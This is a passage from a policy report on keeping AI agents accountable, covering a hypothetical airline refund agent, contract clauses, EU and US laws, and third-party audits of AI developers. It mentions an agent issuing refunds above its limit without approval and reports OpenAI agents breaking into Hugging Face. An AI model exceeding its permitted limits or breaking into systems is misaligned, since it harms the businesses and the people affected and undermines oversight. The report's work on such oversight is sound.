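None of these duties requires the airline to keep R1, R4 or R5, or to record whether it did. R2 has a basis in data protection law and R3 in consumer law, but neither law requires a regression test or an approval step for prompt edits. The airline can delete the payment check without telling any AI regulator.

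The airline could adopt the high-risk rules voluntarily, since Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that the rules' basic design suits any AI system. It would define acceptable performance before launch, monitor performance afterwards, and decide in advance which changes require a new assessment. But it could drop these commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

### Changes that users cannot see

Even when these laws apply, a company can make a permitted change that confuses users. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when even expert users can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input.

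They illustrate it with a system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer her or keep monitoring her. Eight months after launch, the provider retrains the model because the hospital's scanners have new software. Average accuracy rises slightly and the system stays within its assessed limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice in borderline cases changes more easily. The doctors had learned when to trust the old version, and part of what they learned is now wrong.

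Suppose a doctor then keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that its system stayed within the permitted limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but nobody can show that this doctor knew about an update made four days earlier. The AI Act might well require no new assessment of the update, and an FDA plan could also permit the update.

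Announcing every update would not solve the problem, because people would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The provider measures the system on several dimensions at launch, t₀, and again after each update, tᵢ. It informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m is the list of measurements, Δ is a measure of the distance between two such lists, and ε is a limit set for the particular use. The simplest distance adds up the absolute differences. For the airline, with invented compliance rates and a limit of 2 points, the result might be:

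| | At launch | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| R3 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| R4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Distance from launch | | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Distance from previous version | | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

The second update triggers a notice because the rule compares it with the launch version. If the rule compared each update with the previous version, the slow decline would never trigger a notice, however long it continued. But once the system has moved far enough from the launch version, even a trivial update triggers a notice until somebody resets the baseline.

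A larger weakness is that the rule detects only changes in what the provider measures. If an update breaks as many cases as it fixes, the distance is zero, though the airline could also measure the share of answers that changed. The provider also chooses the measurements and the limit, and has some interest in choosing ones that rarely require an announcement. Ferrario and Hatherley have not yet tested the method with real users.

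A second proposal concerns the underlying general-purpose models. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI website summarising research by the Future Society, covers 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025. It classifies 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and only 4.8% as mainly improving safety or security. The first figure counts new features and wider availability as potential increases in risk, whether or not any harm followed. Updated models also did better on standard tests than their first releases. Changelogs contain only what developers chose to announce, so the study can't measure unannounced changes.

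The post recommends a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features, or extend a model to new platforms, and a lighter one or none for minor improvements. It also recommends that developers publish standardised documentation of every change. This needn't conflict with Ferrario and Hatherley's warning about overload, since they too want complete records for auditors and short notices for users.

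Article 53 of the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them, such as the airline, up-to-date documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open-source models. The documentation needn't list behaviours that changed since the last version. The airline also has to measure the effect on R1 itself, because the developer has never seen R1.

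It then has to tell the right people. A supervisor who approves refunds might need one line in her queue: "New model since Monday. It now proposes more refunds for missed connections." Ferrario and Hatherley want users to acknowledge such notices, so that later investigators can establish who knew. But a click proves only that the notice appeared on her screen, and a supervisor who has stopped reading approval requests may not read the notice either.

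## Contracts, company commitments and outside auditors

No AI law obliges the airline to keep R1, so any obligation has to come from a promise, which a supplier can make to the airline in a contract. Developers also publish promises about their models and their own conduct, and three US states have passed laws that hold the largest developers to some of these. Of the three, only Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check whether developers comply.

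### Two contracts for one agent

Suppose the airline buys its agent from a supplier, which builds it on a developer's model. The supplier runs the prompt and the gate, so it can promise that no refund above 500 dollars goes out without approval. The developer doesn't control the payment code, so it can reasonably make promises only about the model, for example that a snapshot will stay available and unchanged for a year.

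Six kinds of clause matter most:

| Clause | What it should settle | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named snapshot | The exact version, and whether hidden prompts and serving software may change beneath it | The model changes but its name doesn't |
| Notice of change | How many days, and for which parts of the system | The airline hears about a change from its customers |
| Agreed tests | The cases, their number, the pass mark and who runs them | Each side runs a test that suits it |
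| Access to logs | The fields, the delivery time and how long they are kept | Nobody can tell whether a refund had approval |
| Exit help | Months of continued service, and export of logs, prompts and test cases | Open complaints disappear with the supplier |
| Remedies | A fixed sum per breach and a right to leave | The airline has to prove its loss in court |

A test clause is of little use unless it requires enough cases. Suppose the parties agree that a new version passes if it breaks R3 at most once in 100 cases. A version that complies 99% of the time would fail about one time in four, and a version that complies 97% of the time would pass about one time in five. With a test of 765 cases that allows at most 13 failures, each of these errors would occur about 2% of the time, provided the cases are independent.

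The developers' standard terms offer an operator much less. In the versions in force in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied their services to businesses "as is" and didn't guarantee accurate output. With some exceptions, they limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If each chat costs about 26 cents, as in FORGE's airline tests, and the airline has 100,000 chats a year, that limit is about 26,000 dollars, or about 40 refunds of 640 dollars. Anthropic did promise at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, which is barely longer than the eight weeks a 5% release would need to reach 765 chats.

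Large customers can negotiate better terms. A smaller airline probably has to rely on its supplier, which may promise the airline more than its own contract with the developer supports.

### A vague and a measurable clause for R1

A supplier's lawyer might propose this:

> The Supplier shall use reasonable efforts to ensure that the Agent issues refunds responsibly and in line with the Airline's policies.

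The airline could propose this instead:

> 1. The Supplier shall not let refunds, vouchers and credits on one booking exceed 500 US dollars in total unless the Airline's approval system has first recorded a supervisor's approval naming the customer, the booking and the amount. Each approval covers one payment.
> 2. The Supplier shall send the Airline a record of every payment, with its approval number, by noon the next day.
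> 3. If a payment needs approval and its record shows none, it counts as unapproved.
> 4. The Supplier shall pay the Airline the amount of each unapproved payment within 30 days. After three unapproved payments in one calendar month, the Airline may end the contract.
> 5. Only a document signed by both parties can change this clause.

Suppose the agent pays 640 dollars without approval. Under the first clause, the supplier can point out that the system prompt contained the limit and that most models obey such sentences most of the time. A court could decide whether this amounted to reasonable efforts, but the case would cost the airline far more than 640 dollars. Under the second clause, the airline can compare two records and invoice the supplier.

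| Question | Vague clause | Measurable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check compliance? | Only by arguing about what was reasonable | Yes, a program can compare payments with approvals |
| Who may complain? | The airline | The airline |
| Who sees the evidence? | Mainly the supplier | Both parties, from the next day |
| What does a breach cost? | Whatever loss the airline can prove | The amount of the payment, and after three breaches possibly the contract |
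| Who may change the rule? | The airline, by editing its policies, so the parties may dispute which version applied | Both parties together |

The third item covers records that lack an approval field. The contract makes the supplier bear the cost when approval is in doubt, which gives the supplier a reason to keep the field. The airline still needs its bank statement to find payments that the supplier never reported.

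The fixed sum should stay close to the likely loss. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, so the airline might recover less by demanding a million dollars per refund than by demanding a modest sum.

Even the better clause protects only the airline, which can waive it at any time. A customer waiting for an answer under R5 isn't a party to the contract. The airline could put R5 into its own conditions for passengers, with a payment of, say, 50 dollars for every complaint it answers late. Customers would then have a claim and know when to make it.

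### Clauses that a regulator dictates

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025, prescribes what their contracts for digital services must cover, so a bank can't simply accept a supplier's standard terms. The Act's definition of these services is broad enough to include a language model served over the internet. Every such contract must describe the service levels, set notice periods for termination, and provide a way to get the data back if the supplier fails or stops the service.

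The requirements are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function. The contract must then include precise performance targets and oblige the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service. It must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. The bank, an auditor it appoints and the financial supervisor must have unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier, including the right to copy important documents on site.

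The Act specifies what a clause must cover but lets the parties set the required level. A bank whose AI agent refunds disputed card payments could set a target for the service's availability without setting one for how reliably the agent complies with a refund limit. The Act would give the bank the right to inspect the records, but they would include an approval field only if someone had asked for one.

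A US executive order of July 2025, by contrast, regulates model outputs. It told federal agencies to require in their contracts that language models be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and politically neutral. If a supplier doesn't comply and fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. Suppliers can disclose any ideological judgements built into a model by sharing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

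Separate purchasing guidance from April 2025 covers more ordinary matters, such as data portability, monitoring and notice of new AI features. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

The order attaches a serious remedy to a rule when compliance is hard to measure. Nobody can check an answer about a contested historical event against an approval record. In practice, the agency decides what counts as neutral, and a supplier that disagrees has to dispute the decision with its own customer. An airline that tried to impose similar terms on a large developer would lack the government's bargaining power.

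### Published policies that their author can rewrite

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Safety policies describe the company's own conduct, such as which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections it requires before releasing a model that has them. Operators can read both kinds of document, but that doesn't make either one a promise to them. The airline could try to change this by naming a dated edition in its contract, so that later revisions don't affect what the developer owes it.

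The most prominent revision so far is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the company had pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

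Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Less careful developers would continue and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also pointed out that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that a single company can't achieve some of the strongest protections without government help.

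Critics replied that competition was the pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand. Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had reviewed a draft. He told *Time* that he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's first argument has some force, because a pledge that a company no longer intends to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the pledge in 2023, because it already had competitors then. The revision shows how little such a document binds the company that wrote it. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic had paused, but the company held most of the evidence on whether it should. Anyone could complain in public, and breaking the pledge would have lost Anthropic goodwill,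 but the company could change the rule before the question of a breach arose.

A company can revise its safety policy without weakening it. A policy from 2023 would miss many of the things agents can do now, and a company that could never revise its policy would probably promise very little. A better protection than banning revisions is to have different people propose and approve each change, as the airline does for its prompt, or to require notice before a change takes effect. A law can add a penalty for ignoring the current version.

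### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does this for the largest developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law closely follows both in its definitions, thresholds and structure. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

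The three laws turn a published policy into a legal duty in four steps:

1. The developer has to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.
2. It has to comply with that framework.
3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.
4. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks these rules, up to a million dollars per violation in California.

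The second step is the important one because it makes failing to follow the framework a violation in itself. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety policy might have faced a complaint about deceptive advertising.

The developer still writes the framework and may change it. In California and Illinois, the developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days of making it, so the policy outsiders read may be up to a month out of date. A company could drop a pledge to pause without breaking either law, as long as it published the change and its reasons on time and the framework still covered the required subjects.

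A company can also keep an ambitious promise out of the framework from the start. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A sensible reason to separate them is that a penalty for missing a target encourages companies to set easy targets. But readers have to know which document the state can enforce.

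The laws leave out almost everything the airline cares about. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The agent would have to issue more than 1.5 million unapproved refunds of 640 dollars in one incident to reach that sum. The laws don't cover an operator that only uses someone else's model, and they don't require a developer to follow its published description of how the model should treat system prompts.

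California and New York also rely largely on developers to report whether they complied. A bill in the New York legislature would add third-party verification, but it was still in committee according to Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026).

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois already took that step in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the state House passed the bill 110 to 0 and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Latham & Watkins notes that neither the California nor the New York law has a comparable audit requirement.

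From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* answers the main questions about independence as follows:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, but the payment can't depend on the result |
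| What connections are off limits? | A financial interest of either party in the other |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| What may the developer restrict? | Taking notes, copying, keeping or removing material, and reviewing it off the premises |
| What does the public get? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |

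The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit concerns the company's conduct, so a clean report doesn't certify that a model is safe. If the framework requires little, the developer can pass easily.

A ban on payments that depend on the result prevents the crudest form of influence, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. The Act also doesn't limit how long the same auditor may stay, so an auditor who expects to keep a client for ten years risks losing ten years of fees over one harsh report.

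The restrictions on copying could also weaken the audit. An auditor who may read documents only at the developer's office, without taking notes, would struggle to prove what she saw if the developer later disputed her finding, because only the developer would have the documents. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of her report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but the Act has no such rule for the evidence behind the report. By contrast, the EU's rules for banks' suppliers allow inspectors to copy important documents.

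The state also gets the redacted version. The statute gives the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general access "with redactions", although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes them as receiving full reports. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the kind of redaction and the reason for it.

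A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

The best evidence on companies paying their own auditors comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true values were higher.

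For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about a developer's internal controls. Still, Illinois has adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, and its only safeguard is a ban on result-based pay and financial interests.

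Rules and inspections don't guarantee good work either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors of companies listed in the US, found serious gaps in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In each of these audits, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. The companies' accounts may still have been correct. The board also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. AI auditors in Illinois will begin without the detailed standards and inspector that this older profession has.

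A 2026 investigation raised a different problem of independence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to an article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page, METR investigated using a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model use free. A non-profit investigator might not have been able to analyse that much evidence without the free credits, and a model may overlook the same things as its close relatives, though neither point shows that the findings were wrong.

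It is unclear whether such help breaks the Illinois rule. Free credits for one investigation may not be a "financial interest" in the developer, and the developer has to provide access anyway. A fee that covers the auditor's computing costs, or a model from another company, would raise less doubt.

Critics also doubt that enough competent auditors exist. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, writes that the auditing profession the law requires does not exist. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. They have until 2028 to show that they can, and at first they will have only a handful of possible clients.

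### California starts with the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a voluntary credential. By January 2028, a state agency must set the conditions under which an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor, for instance over misleading reports.

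The law gives companies one incentive to have their AI systems audited, because an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a system, though it doesn't settle the case.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people from offering, selling or conducting audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI systems. CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), describes a public registry through which people can report an auditor's misconduct. A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

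Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that auditors may not assess their own earlier work and must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. People who leave a company must wait a year before working on an audit of anything they were responsible for there.

The legislature softened one rule. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as that work ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's independence rules under certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has such rules.

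BSA, a software industry association, called SB 813 premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. That is accurate, but if California later requires audits, it will already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones, whereas Illinois will require audits in 2028 and is relying on good auditors being available by then. California may require audits soon. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to meet some deadlines about a year early and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

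California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

The airline could use these laws without being subject to an audit duty. An audit of the controls that keep its fare statements accurate might count as a covered audit, because R3 has a basis in consumer law. No law requires R1, but the airline can write an audit arrangement that borrows from the Gujarat experiment into its supplier contract. The two companies could agree on three audit firms in advance and draw one by lot each year, so that neither could reward an auditor with next year's work. They could pay the chosen firm a fixed fee from a joint account and have a second firm recheck 20 of its cases.

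### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
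- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It is also voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It looks weak beside the Illinois Act:

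| Question | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check compliance? | Partly, from the redacted audit report | Only from what the companies choose to publish |
| Who may complain? | Anyone can report a serious incident to the state, but only the attorney general can sue | Anyone, in public |
| Who sees the evidence? | The auditor, and the state and the public in redacted form | The company's own team, its auditor and its board committee |
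| What does a breach cost? | Up to 1 million dollars, then up to 3 million | No legal penalty |
| Who may change the rule? | The legislature for the Act, the developer for its framework | The signatories |

The accord goes further than the Illinois Act in two respects. Its controls are meant to ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended", which covers far more than catastrophes, and it explicitly includes models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. It also names a body inside each company that must be told bad news, whereas the Illinois Act doesn't require the audit report to go to the board.

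Supporters can also point to the accord's own suggestion that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a form of voluntary self-policing until then. Signing it probably won't excuse a company from the Illinois audit. A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal document instead, but only if the state designates that document and it requires third-party audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

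The airline gains no rights from the accord and may never learn what an auditor found at its model's developer. To find out, it needs a contract that entitles it to the audit summary and to notice of any finding that affects the snapshot it uses.
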